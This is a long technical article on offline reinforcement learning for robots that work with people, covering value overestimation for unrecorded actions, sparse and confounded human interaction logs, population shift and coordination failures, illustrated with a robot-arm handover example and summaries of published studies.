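# Safety and reliability of offline reinforcement learning in human-robot interaction

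## Learning from recorded data for robots that work with people

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program from a fixed log of interactions in which someone or something else chose the actions. The program takes no actions during training. An algorithm uses the log to search for a rule that would earn more reward. In human-robot interaction, the log might cover an arm passing tools to a mechanic, a delivery robot crossing a busy hall, or a talking robot listening to its user. With this method, nobody has to stand beside a robot while it learns by trial and error. But the log captures how particular people responded to a particular way of behaving, and people may respond differently to a robot that follows the new rule.

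So far, few studies have combined offline reinforcement learning with human-robot interaction. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) notes that researchers seldom build offline reinforcement learning into human-robot control loops that keep the human continuously in charge. Many of the most closely related studies use simulated people or copy recorded behaviour without trying to improve on it.

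### Rewards, values and updates

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) defines by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. At each time step the robot is in a state s, which might include its own speed and the positions of people nearby. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

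A designer has to define the reward numerically. In *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2023), a simulated robot receives 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian, which also ends the run. It receives a smaller penalty for passing too close to a pedestrian. Otherwise, it gains or loses a small amount depending on whether its last step brought it closer to the goal.

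A policy should do well over the whole task, so the quantity to maximise is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

Many offline methods estimate Q-values with the Bellman update, which rests on a simple identity: the value of acting now is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Each row of the log holds a state, an action, a reward and a next state. From that row the algorithm computes a target,

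r + γ · Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would choose in the next state, and shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target. With a reward of 1, a γ of 0.9 and a next Q-value of 8, the target is 8.2, so an estimate of 7 moves up. In Q-learning, a common version, a′ is whichever action currently has the highest Q-value. The log supplies s′ but has no say over a′, which may be an action that nobody ever recorded in that state, and estimates for such actions tend to come out too high.

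Suppose a robot arm hands parts to a worker at slow, medium or fast speed. The log holds equal numbers of slow and medium handovers, with average returns of 6 and 8, and no fast ones. If each handover counts as a single decision, the Q-values for slow and medium are those averages. The log has no returns to average for fast handovers, but a neural network trained on it will still output a Q-value for them.

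### Online learning, replay and imitation

An online learner acts, observes the result, updates its policy and acts again. It would estimate the value of a fast handover by trying fast handovers with the worker.

Off-policy learning can improve one policy with data that another policy produced. This lets a robot reuse old experience, but it does not make the learning offline. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), a person and a learning program shared control of a task. After every 500 steps of live interaction, the program ran 20,000 updates on stored transitions, which the paper calls offline updates, and then resumed interaction with the person. The full training took 3,500 live steps and 45 minutes, and ten other participants each spent about half an hour on a similar procedure. If the program overrated an action in one round,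 data from the next round could reveal the mistake. Liu, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes offline learning by the absence of this correction, since the dataset is fixed and no new data will arrive.

Behaviour cloning also trains from a fixed log, but it ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions. It therefore reproduces the good and bad habits of whatever produced the data, which Liu calls the behaviour policy. On the handover log, a clone would choose slow half the time and medium half the time, for an average return of 7. Offline reinforcement learning uses the returns and would choose medium every time, for a return of 8, unless a wrong estimate for fast led it to choose fast instead.

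A simpler method is to discard the low-return recordings and clone the rest, which Liu describes as often a strong baseline. Q-values improve on this in longer tasks. One recording may show how to reach a useful intermediate state, and another how to continue from there, though no single recording shows both. Bellman updates pass value backwards from the second recording to the first, so the learned policy can combine the two, which practitioners call stitching.

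### The person inside the environment

For a robot alone in a cell, the transition function is physics. Beside a person, the next state also depends on what the person does. Write h for the human response: reaching out, stepping back, looking away. Then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ P(h | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, h).

The last factor gives the physical outcome once both the robot and the person have moved. The factor before it gives the probability of each of the person's possible responses to the robot's action in that situation. The sum averages the last factor over those responses.

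Suppose workers reach for the part in nine medium handovers out of ten and pull back in the tenth, and that the transfer succeeds exactly when they reach. The transition probability for a successful transfer is then 0.9. An algorithm can estimate that figure from the log without a model of people, but the figure depends on both the arm and those workers. The 8 in the handover example also depends on both.

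People also differ in ways that sensors can't measure directly. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) represents the person's current goal or plan as a latent strategy z, which the robot has to infer. The next state follows P(s′ | s, a, z) and the next strategy follows P(z′ | s, a, z), so the robot's action a can affect both. In a cooking task, for example, a person might plan to fetch onions but switch to tomatoes if their partner keeps blocking the onions. An algorithm that leaves out z learns an average over the mix of strategies in the recorded data.

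### Where the logs come from

Some logs record two people interacting, with no robot. The researcher treats one person as the behaviour policy and the other as the environment. Hong and colleagues did this with pairs of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. For one of their experiments, they recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps under the ordinary rules, and 5 more in which one player had a side task that the other did not know about. The recordings showed players putting plates down on a counter and picking up plates that lay nearby. The learned policy combined these behaviours and set a plate beside its partner, who then served the soup. The researchers checked that this manoeuvre did not appear in the recordings.

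In an early use of the idea for robots, Hussain, Erzin and colleagues tried to teach a robot when to laugh (*Speech Driven Backchannel Generation Using Deep Q-Network for Enhancing Engagement*, 2019). Laughs are a kind of backchannel, the small signals, such as nods and smiles, that a listener gives while someone else talks. The researchers called their method batch reinforcement learning, an older name for offline reinforcement learning, and used about ten hours of recorded dialogue between pairs of professional actors. One actor's laughs were the actions, and the state summarized the other actor's last second of speech in 209 numbers. The reward measured engagement by how often the pair made eye contact, took turns promptly or gave backchannels within a 15-second window. The researchers sampled the dialogue 40 times a second and reused it with the actors' roles swapped, which produced about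 3 million rows of data.

The learned policy had a higher estimated return than the actors, but its longest laugh lasted 46 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the longest in the recordings. A policy from an older algorithm laughed for as long as 198 seconds. Hussain and colleagues found that average reward was higher in stretches with laughter, but part of that link probably arose because laughs are among the events that the reward counts. In a companion paper, *Batch Recurrent Q-Learning for Backchannel Generation Towards Engaging Agents* (2019), laughter made up about 1.5% of the data, yet the learned policies laughed more often than they stayed quiet until the researchers imposed a threshold. Neither paper tested a robot with a live listener. The recordings contained nothing close to a three-minute laugh, so the data could not show how one would affect engagement. Discomfort that set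 in slowly would also have had little effect on the estimated return, because with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one.

Teleoperation produces logs of people interacting with a robot that a human is driving. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a hidden operator steered a mobile robot that fetched and carried items for 20 people while they built and painted wooden birdhouses. The sessions lasted about an hour each and contain 565 handovers in total. The data include the operator's commands and the participant's upper-body pose every tenth of a second. Tian and colleagues used imitation learning, training their policy to copy the operator's timing and choice of position. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data would also need a reward for each step.

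Data from scripted controllers takes less effort to collect. Zhou and colleagues ran a standard collision-avoidance rule in a simulated crowd whose pedestrians followed the same rule, and added random noise to the robot's actions so that the log would include some departures from it. *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning* (2025) used a simulated crowd in which the robot was invisible to the pedestrians, so the log contains no pedestrian reactions to the robot. Scripted recordings can also involve real people. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used brain recordings from 21 people. In one condition, the participants watched a robot whose controller deliberately mixed good and bad actions in roughly equal shares, and in another they drove the robot themselves. Training combined this log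 with new practice in simulation, so it was only partly offline.

Finally, researchers can observe people. For *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023) had 13 people wear a sensor suite and walk about 100 kilometres through public spaces over some 20 hours. The walker can stand in for the robot, but passers-by were making room for a person rather than a robot. *ACME* (Marpally, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides 43.5 hours of pedestrian tracks from overhead cameras and 29.35 hours of sensor data from robots that people operated in crowds, collected across eight sites in five countries. Overhead tracks include no robot commands and are mainly used to train models that predict where people will walk.

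### Why use a log, and what can go wrong

Learning from recorded data can avoid several problems with training a robot through live interaction with people. Akalin and Loutfi observe that live training takes so long that users tire and lose interest, and that it wears out the hardware. Hussain and colleagues cite a greeting robot that trained on people for 14 days. A policy also performs worst early in training, and Zhou and colleagues point out that its exploration in a crowd puts pedestrians at risk of collisions. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for reusing recordings of nine people who had worked with automated assistance on a multitasking console.

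Simulation is an alternative to recorded data, and it works well enough for grasping or walking. Simulating interaction, however, requires a model of the person, and Hong and colleagues argue that human biases are too many and too varied to specify by hand. Recorded data contains real human responses if people took part in the recording. Using it still exposes some people to risk, since someone had to work beside the behaviour policy during recording and someone will be the first to work with the learned policy.

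The risk to that first person depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues describe robots in public spaces that get stuck in dense crowds, surprise pedestrians or cause collisions. A robot arm that hands over parts can strike a hand that arrives early, or keep pushing after the part has reached the person's palm. Harm to the work is less visible. Tian and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to the ergonomics of each handover may assist too much and lower a worker's well-being over repeated interactions.

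A robot's small error can injure a person who trusts it too much. Marpally and colleagues point to evidence that people infer a robot's abilities from its appearance, so a worker might assume a sleek arm is safe and leave a hand in its path. Because the person is part of the environment, a policy can also raise its return by influencing the person. Hong and colleagues note that this influence can help or harm. An agent with information its partner lacks can coach the partner, but an agent with the wrong objective can lead people to perform worse. For example, an arm rewarded only for throughput might learn to hurry the worker.

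Training on recorded data does not by itself rule out any of these outcomes. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares families of learning methods by the guarantees they offer once a controller is running. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns values or policies without a model of the dynamics and includes the offline methods described here.

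## How values are overestimated for actions missing from the log

In the handover log from the previous section, slow handovers return 6 on average, medium ones return 8, and there are no fast ones. A neural network that extrapolates linearly from these two averages gives fast handovers a Q-value of 10. Suppose their true return is −5, because the arm arrives so abruptly that it startles the worker. The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, so it hands over every part fast. Its estimated return is 10 but its actual return is −5, while even behaviour cloning would have averaged 7.

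Training does not correct the 10, because it reduces the network's error only on recorded rows. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data do not contain. Missing actions are the most obvious cause, but having too few examples of an action can have a similar effect. If workers pull back from one medium handover in ten, a log with only five medium handovers will probably contain no case of a worker pulling back. Training also fits the network best to the most common actions in the log, while the new policy may favour rare ones.

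### Why the errors lean upwards

Extrapolated values can be too high or too low. An estimate of 2 for fast would have been a harmless error, because the policy would have stayed with medium. The policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, so it selects overvalued actions and leaves undervalued ones unused. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) illustrates this with one recorded action and two unrecorded ones, where taking the maximum selects the unrecorded action with the inflated value.

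The bias appears even if the estimates are right on average. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives it from Jensen's inequality. With Q for the estimates and Q* for the true values,

E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] ≥ maxₐ Q*(s, a).

Suppose two unrecorded actions are each worth 5, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. At least one estimate is 7 in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 6. With five such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 6.9. A robot arm that can vary its speed, height and angle continuously has far more than five actions to choose from.

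### How the error reaches recorded actions

Overestimating the value of a fast handover also inflates the values of earlier actions. Suppose the arm first picks the part up, for a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. With an estimate of 10 for a fast handover, the Bellman target for picking up is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The true value is 7.2 if the arm then hands over at medium speed, and −4.5 under the policy that chooses a fast handover. Even if the log contains thousands of pick-ups, their Q-value will be wrong because the target depends on the estimate for a fast handover. If the arm could instead slide the part across the bench for a return of 8, the inflated 9 would make picking up look better than sliding, even though the log covers both actions well.

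Using a network's own estimates as training targets is called bootstrapping. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe how errors accumulate through it:

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · maxₐ′ E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)].

Here ζₖ is the total error in the Q-value after k rounds of updates, and δₖ is the gap between the new estimate and its target in round k. Each round adds its own error to the discounted error of the next state. If δ is the same everywhere, the bound grows towards δ/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times δ when γ is 0.99. Training never directly reduces δ for unrecorded actions, so Kumar and colleagues expect it to be large for those actions.

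Overestimates can also compound during training. Gulcehre and colleagues point out that neural networks are smooth, so an update that raises the value of one action tends to raise the values of similar actions. Raising the estimate for medium handovers can therefore raise the estimate for fast ones, which raises the next round of targets. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that under some conditions the values grow without limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes taking the maximum as "dangerous offline". Research on the problem continues, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes computing targets only from actions whose values are less uncertain.

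### What trying the action would change

An online learner could start with the same estimate of 10. It would try a fast handover and receive −5. If each trial moves the estimate halfway to the observed return, one trial brings it down to 2.5, and the policy goes back to medium-speed handovers after startling one worker. Offline, the first fast handover happens after training has finished, and the policy repeats it with every worker.

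Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged hopping robot to measure how much this correction matters. Two agents trained on the same stream of data with the same algorithm, but only one of them controlled the robot. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, an agent trained on a million steps recorded from an expert policy. It soon began choosing actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

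Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the paired experiment on 57 Atari games. On average, the active and passive agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training. The performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%.

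In the same study, Ostrovski and colleagues tested how much bootstrapping contributes by training the passive agent on targets computed by the active agent's network. The overestimation vanished, yet the passive agent still played badly in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, but that the root cause is the network extrapolating from data that cover too few actions. The handover example is consistent with this, because the policy chooses the fast handover even though the task has a single decision and no next state to bootstrap from. A method can therefore stop values from exploding and still leave a policy that chooses badly.

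More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Kumar and colleagues trained on expert recordings of a simulated running robot and got policies with negative returns and very large positive Q-values. Adding recordings did not close the gap between the two. Likewise, ten thousand more slow and medium handovers would leave the estimate for fast ones at 10. Variety helps more. In the Atari experiments, the passive agents did relatively better when the active agent acted more randomly. To collect such data, however, a robot that works with people would have to act randomly around a person.

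### Five people playing checkers

Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, accepted that drawback in a setting where a bad action does little harm. They recorded five people playing American checkers against Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face. The robot had to learn how to react to the player's mood. Each of its nine actions combined an angry, happy or neutral expression with a choice to make the game harder, make it easier or leave it unchanged. The 18 states combined who was ahead, the player's facial expression and whether a wearable sensor detected physiological arousal. Two-thirds of the reward depended on the player's emotional response and one-third on the game, where the robot gained if the player was losing.

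The robot chose its actions at random during recording. The sessions lasted about 36 minutes each and produced 232 steps in total. The log covers 63% of the 162 possible combinations of state and action, so about 60 never occurred. The others occurred a little over twice each on average.

Chu and colleagues trained six algorithms with 48 settings each on three splits of the data, for 864 training runs. They compared each learned policy's estimated value at the start of a session with the average discounted return in the log, −1.36.

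| Algorithm | Mean estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | −0.39 | −1.13 | 0.13 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2.24 | 1.45 | 3.31 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | 29.75 | 3.70 | 323.68 |

Every estimate is above −1.36. Conservative Q-learning, which penalises high values for actions outside the log, came closest, with a best error of 0.23. Neural fitted Q iteration, an older algorithm, estimated an impossible 323.68. No return can exceed 100, because no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, and a session of average length could return at most about 37. Chu and colleagues suggest that this algorithm diverged because it computes its targets with the network being trained instead of a slower-changing copy, which would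 keep them more stable. The figures also favour all six algorithms, because they use each run's estimate from the point in training where it was closest to the logged return.

For the other five algorithms, the comparison does not show whether a high estimate reflects overestimation or a better policy. The random behaviour policy earned −1.36, but the estimates are for learned policies, which should do better. If a learned policy would truly earn 2 with these players, an algorithm that estimated its value at exactly 2 would be given an error of 3.36, while an estimate of −1.13 would be given an error of 0.23 despite being more than 3 too low. Conservative Q-learning may therefore have been the most accurate of the six or only the most pessimistic.

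Chu and colleagues took their measure from Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, but the original study compared each learned policy's estimated value with the return that policy actually earned. Paine and colleagues worked in simulation, so they could run each policy for 100 episodes to measure its return. Nearly all the estimates were too high. In the extreme cases, which involved a simulated humanoid, the algorithm with the highest estimates produced the worst policies. Chu and colleagues did not try any of their learned policies on people, so nobody knows whether one would have improved a player's mood.

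### Why interaction logs are thin

The checkers log is very small, but the reasons for its size are common. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, argue that cost, safety and ethics make it infeasible to collect human interaction data on a large scale. For handovers, they used an existing dataset of 13 pairs of people passing objects to each other. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies, with a median of 36 participants. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, had so little data on how patients behave that they trained their robot on a simulated patient.

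Robots that work alone can fill a log much faster because they don't have to wait for a person to react. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, left three-fingered robots to push and lift cubes unattended, and collected 2.8 million transitions per dataset for pushing and 3.6 million for lifting. The pushing data took 16 hours to record, about five times as long as the checkers sessions, but contain some 12,000 times as many steps. The cube-pushing robots chose an action 50 times a second, whereas the checkers robot chose one roughly every 47 seconds.

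Logs are also harder to learn from when the robot's operators differ in skill. In the standard reference on this, *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), six people of mixed skill teleoperated simulated arms, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. Nobody shared the workspace with the robot, so the study tests learning from how people control a robot, not from how they respond to one. When the task was to move a drink can into a bin, behaviour cloning with a memory of past observations succeeded in 100% of attempts, compared with 62.7% for batch-constrained Q-learning and 22% for conservative Q-learning. On data generated by a program, batch-constrained Q-learning beat cloning at the same task, 75.3% to 68.7%.

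A simpler test gave stronger evidence against offline reinforcement learning. One operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions, so the rewards showed which recordings to follow. Batch-constrained Q-learning succeeded 44.7% of the time and conservative Q-learning 6%, while cloning with memory, which ignores rewards, reached 70%. Mandlekar and colleagues did not report whether overestimated values caused these failures. They identify another difficulty, that people act on what happened earlier as well as on what they currently see. Two operators in the same recorded state may therefore act differently for reasons the state does not include.

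Methods have improved since then, most clearly in imitation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports results on the same six-operator data for policies that predict a short sequence of actions instead of one at a time. Success rose from 77.8% to 93.9% on the can task and from 43.4% to 75.2% on the harder task of fitting a square nut over a rod.

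*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies the idea to Q-values by estimating the value of five actions in a row, so each update uses five recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate. On 25 simulated tasks, the method succeeded 52% of the time after offline training, compared with 51% for the best single-action method. After a further million steps of online practice, the rates were 86% and 63%. Most of the advantage therefore came from online practice, which offline learning is meant to avoid. Li and colleagues also caution that committing to several actions at once may work poorly where a robot needs rapid feedback, as it would when a person reaches across its path.

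Datasets have grown too. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 10,563 episodes, or 164 hours, of a teleoperated two-armed robot sharing a table with a person. They note that earlier large datasets for robot manipulation had no people in the workspace. Only ten human operators took part, in a single environment. Early recordings were inconsistent because pairs given the same instruction divided the work differently. The researchers then began to prescribe the order of the steps.

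Song and colleagues used the data for imitation, so they told operators to pull the arms back whenever a collision was near. In an earlier version of one task, operators had only paused, and the trained policy often collided with the person. A policy that copies the later recordings learns to retreat. But those recordings would contain few, if any, examples of what happens when the arm keeps going, so an algorithm that estimates Q-values from them would have to extrapolate the value of continuing.

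## What recorded data leave out about people

Overestimation starts with actions that are missing or rare in the log. Estimates can also be wrong for an action logged thousands of times, because its result depends on people and the log describes them incompletely. The next site may employ a different mix of workers. The sensors may miss what a worker intends to do. The operator may have relied on a cue that nobody recorded, and the recorded partners may have shared habits that a newcomer lacks. These gaps exist before the learned policy acts and anyone changes their behaviour in response.

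### A different mix of people

In the handover log, medium handovers return 8 on average, and workers pull back from one in ten. Suppose that patient workers always reach for the part, for a return of 9, and that hurried workers always pull back, for a return of −1. At the plant that supplied the log, 90% of workers are patient:

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.

At a second plant, only 40% are patient:

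0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.

If slow handovers return 6 with either kind of worker, the second plant should use slow ones. The learned policy still hands over at medium speed because its estimate of 8 comes from the first plant, and it loses 3 per handover. Medium speed is better only where more than 70% of workers are patient.

A penalty on rare actions does not correct this error, since medium handovers make up half of the log. The estimate of 8 is correct for the workers recorded at the first plant, so another ten thousand recordings from there would only make it more precise.

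Even a log from the right plant can have an unrepresentative mix of workers if it covers only a few people. Chu and colleagues recorded five checkers players, who contributed an average of 46 steps each with a standard deviation of 12, so some players supplied more of the data than others. Suppose someone records five randomly chosen workers at the second plant, each equally often. Medium handovers will look best in the log if at least four of the five are patient, which has about a 9% chance of happening even though most workers at the plant are hurried.

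*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) warns that pooling logs from several sites is not a reliable fix. Equal amounts of data from the two plants would put the average for medium at 5.5. The policy would then choose slow everywhere, which suits the second plant but reduces the first plant's reward by 2 per handover.

Liao and colleagues draw instead on transportability theory, which sets out when a causal result from one population holds in another. The basic condition is that the population makes no difference among people who match on certain recorded variables. Suppose the log labelled each worker as patient or hurried, and each type behaved the same way at both plants. An engineer could then weight the first plant's 9 and −1 by the second plant's 40% and 60% and get 3 without recording any handovers there. This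 requires a label for every worker in the log and a count of each type at the second plant. For harder cases, Liao and colleagues combine several incomplete datasets and choose the policy pessimistically. They mention robotics as an application, but their evidence comes from numerical experiments.

### Intentions that the sensors miss

A robot that could tell patient workers from hurried ones would do better than either fixed speed. At the second plant, it would use medium handovers for the patient workers and slow ones for the rest, averaging 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.2, compared with at most 6 without that information.

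Intentions also change from moment to moment. Two rows of a log may record a hand in the same place, although one worker was about to take the part and the other was about to pick up a screwdriver. The algorithm learns an average of the two, as it does with any latent strategy missing from the state. Logs from the simulated crowd where pedestrians could not see the robot leave out even more, because the pedestrians never reacted to it.

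*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measured in simulation how much a robot benefits from information about the person. In its 37 tasks, an animated person signals what the robot should do, does part of the job, interrupts it or works nearby. The study compared two hand-written controllers that used the same grasps and motion planner and received the positions of all objects. One also received the person's pose, the start and end of each scripted event, and the robot's current subgoal. It succeeded in 99% of trials, and the other in 48%.

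The gap between the controllers varied widely by task. Both always opened a microwave. When the person interrupted the stacking of three bowls, the informed controller always succeeded and the other never did. The informed controller received the subgoal directly, which no camera could supply, so the overall gap of 51 percentage points is closer to an upper limit on the value of better sensing than an estimate of it.

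A policy can fail to use a signal that a camera recorded. In early recordings for HABIT, a dataset of a two-armed robot sharing a table with a person, people pointed at an object as soon as the robot had received its instruction. Song and colleagues found that the policy trained on these recordings began to move before anyone had pointed. They then recorded people pointing after varied delays of up to 30 seconds, and the new policy waited for gestures that came as much as four minutes late. They also put a camera on the person's head, because the robot's cameras often cannot resolve what someone is pointing at. The policies they tested did not use that camera, so its footage was in the dataset but not in the policies' state.

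### Cues that only the operator saw

Suppose a teleoperator runs the arm at another plant and watches the workers. In half of the handovers, the worker nods to show that they are ready, and the operator hands over fast, for a return of 10. In the other half, the worker doesn't nod, and the operator hands over slowly, for a return of 6. The log stores positions and speeds but no nods. Because fast handovers in the log average 10 and slow ones average 6, the learned policy hands over fast every time.

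A fast handover without a nod would return −10, because the arm would strike an unprepared hand. The operator never made one. The learned policy makes one half of the time and averages

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0.

The operator averaged 8, and always handing over slowly would have returned 6. Behaviour cloning would also perform poorly, though less so. A clone would go fast in half of the handovers, regardless of nods, and average 3.

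The nod is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of action and its result. The error arises even if the mix of workers is the same in the log and in use, because the operator matched the action to the worker. The probability of a nod is 1 among the recorded fast handovers, but 0.5 across all the handovers the learned policy will make. More data from the same operator would not change either number.

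*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same structure formally. At each step the environment draws noise, and the demonstrator's action depends on both the state and that noise, which the learner never observes. A learner that chooses its own actions avoids the problem because its choices cannot depend on noise it does not observe. The checkers log also has no hidden confounding of this kind, because the robot picked its actions at random. Teleoperated logs carry more risk, since the operator may respond to a facial expression or a remark that no sensor captured.

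Ordinary pessimism offers little protection against unobserved confounding. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that conservative Q-learning learns values that cannot handle it. The handover example suggests why. Fast handovers make up half of the log, so a penalty on rare actions barely affects them.

One remedy is to prevent the problem during recording. The people who recorded HABIT already knew the order of the steps, so a robot operator could start moving the arm towards an object before the partner had pointed to it. Song and colleagues told both partners to act only after seeing what the other had done, and banned any signal that the recorded observations did not capture. These rules help with new recordings, but for existing ones an algorithm can look for recorded traces of the missing factor, such as a hand position that usually accompanies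 a nod. Liao and colleagues use such traces, called proxies, to estimate what an action would do across the whole population.

### Comparing worlds that fit the same log

If the log contains no usable trace of the cue, an algorithm cannot work out the true value of a fast handover, but it can estimate how much a hidden cue might matter. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche et al., 2023) does this by training several models that explain the same data in different ways.

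Two explanations fit the nod log. In one, nothing is hidden and a fast handover returns 10 with everybody. In the other, half of the workers nod, the operator goes fast only with them, and a fast handover would return 0 on average across all workers. Under both explanations, fast and slow handovers are equally common and return 10 and 6 on average. Pace and colleagues call each explanation a compatible world. A world specifies how often each value of the hidden factor occurs, how the behaviour policy responded to it, and how it affects rewards and next states. It is compatible if it gives every possible trajectory the same probability as the process that produced the log.

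The method then splits the variance of a Q-value into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data. Delphic uncertainty is the variance between compatible worlds, and it remains even with unlimited data and no chance at all. The algorithm subtracts it from the target in the Bellman update:

new target = old target − λ · u(s, a),

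where u is the delphic uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two worlds in the example are equally likely, the value of a fast handover is 10 or 0, which gives a variance of 25. With λ at 0.2, the estimate for fast drops from 10 to 5. Slow handovers return 6 in both worlds and incur no penalty, so the policy switches to slow. With λ at 0.1, fast would keep a value of 7.5 and the policy would still strike unprepared hands. The log alone cannot settle which setting is right.

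In practice, each world is a neural network that takes in a whole trajectory, infers a distribution over the hidden factor, and uses that distribution to predict the recorded actions and returns. Pace and colleagues vary the architecture and the starting assumptions so that the networks converge to different explanations, then compare the values the networks assign to a new policy. The networks cover only some of the possible worlds, so if they all converged to the world without nods, the penalty for fast handovers would be zero.

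The researchers tested delphic uncertainty only in medical settings. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the doctor could see whether a patient was diabetic but the learner could not. Delphic uncertainty did not shrink with more data, and it was highest for the one treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. The researchers also used records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays, from which they removed up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnosis. With all 14 removed, the method scored 62.2, compared with 59.6 for behaviour cloning and 59.3 for conservative Q-learning. With none removed, it scored 67.6 and conservative Q-learning scored 68.2, a difference within the margin of error.

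The intensive-care scores are estimates from recorded data, since nobody treated patients with the learned policies. The evaluation used the removed variables to correct for confounding, but it could not correct for anything the doctors saw but the hospital never recorded. Pace and colleagues expect confounding in medicine to be representative of confounding in other decisions. Robots would be harder in one respect, because the policies in these tests chose from a small set of separate treatments, whereas a robot arm chooses among continuous speeds and positions many times a second.

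### Conventions between partners

Some tasks have several good solutions that work only if both partners choose the same one. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Research on multi-agent learning has found that software agents often fail to coordinate in such tasks when they all learn from a fixed log.

Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, show how training on recorded data can stop agents from coordinating. In their example game, two agents each pick a number and share the product as their reward. A common training method improves each agent's choice against the partner's recorded choices instead of its current ones. In one dataset, the first agent's numbers average −0.02 and the second's 0.04, so the method raises the first agent's number and lowers the second's. If both start at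 1 and each step changes each number by the partner's recorded average, after 50 steps the numbers are 3 and 0 and the reward is zero. Every further step makes the reward more negative. Agents that keep playing together eventually recover, because they collect fresh data on what their partner does now. For another game, Tilbury and colleagues prove that if the recorded choices centre on zero, the method cannot find the best solution even with infinite data.

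Barde, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem*, divide coordination into two problems. The agents have to settle on the same strategy, then adjust their behaviour to each other within it. The researchers tested the first with a game that gives a reward of 1 if both agents go left or both go right, and 0 otherwise. In one log, the first agent went left 75% of the time and the second went right 75% of the time. Agents that cloned their own recorded behaviour scored 0, because one always went left and the other always went right. A multi-agent form of offline Q-learning also scored 0, although the log contains enough examples to learn that matching is rewarded. A single controller choosing for both agents scored 1.

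Barde and colleagues supplied the missing practice by letting the agents interact inside a model of the environment trained on the log. Their agents scored 1 in this game. *CODA* (2026) also attributes the problem to outdated partner behaviour, and generates extra training data that resemble what the current agents would do together. It helps less when the log contains too little behaviour like the current agents' own.

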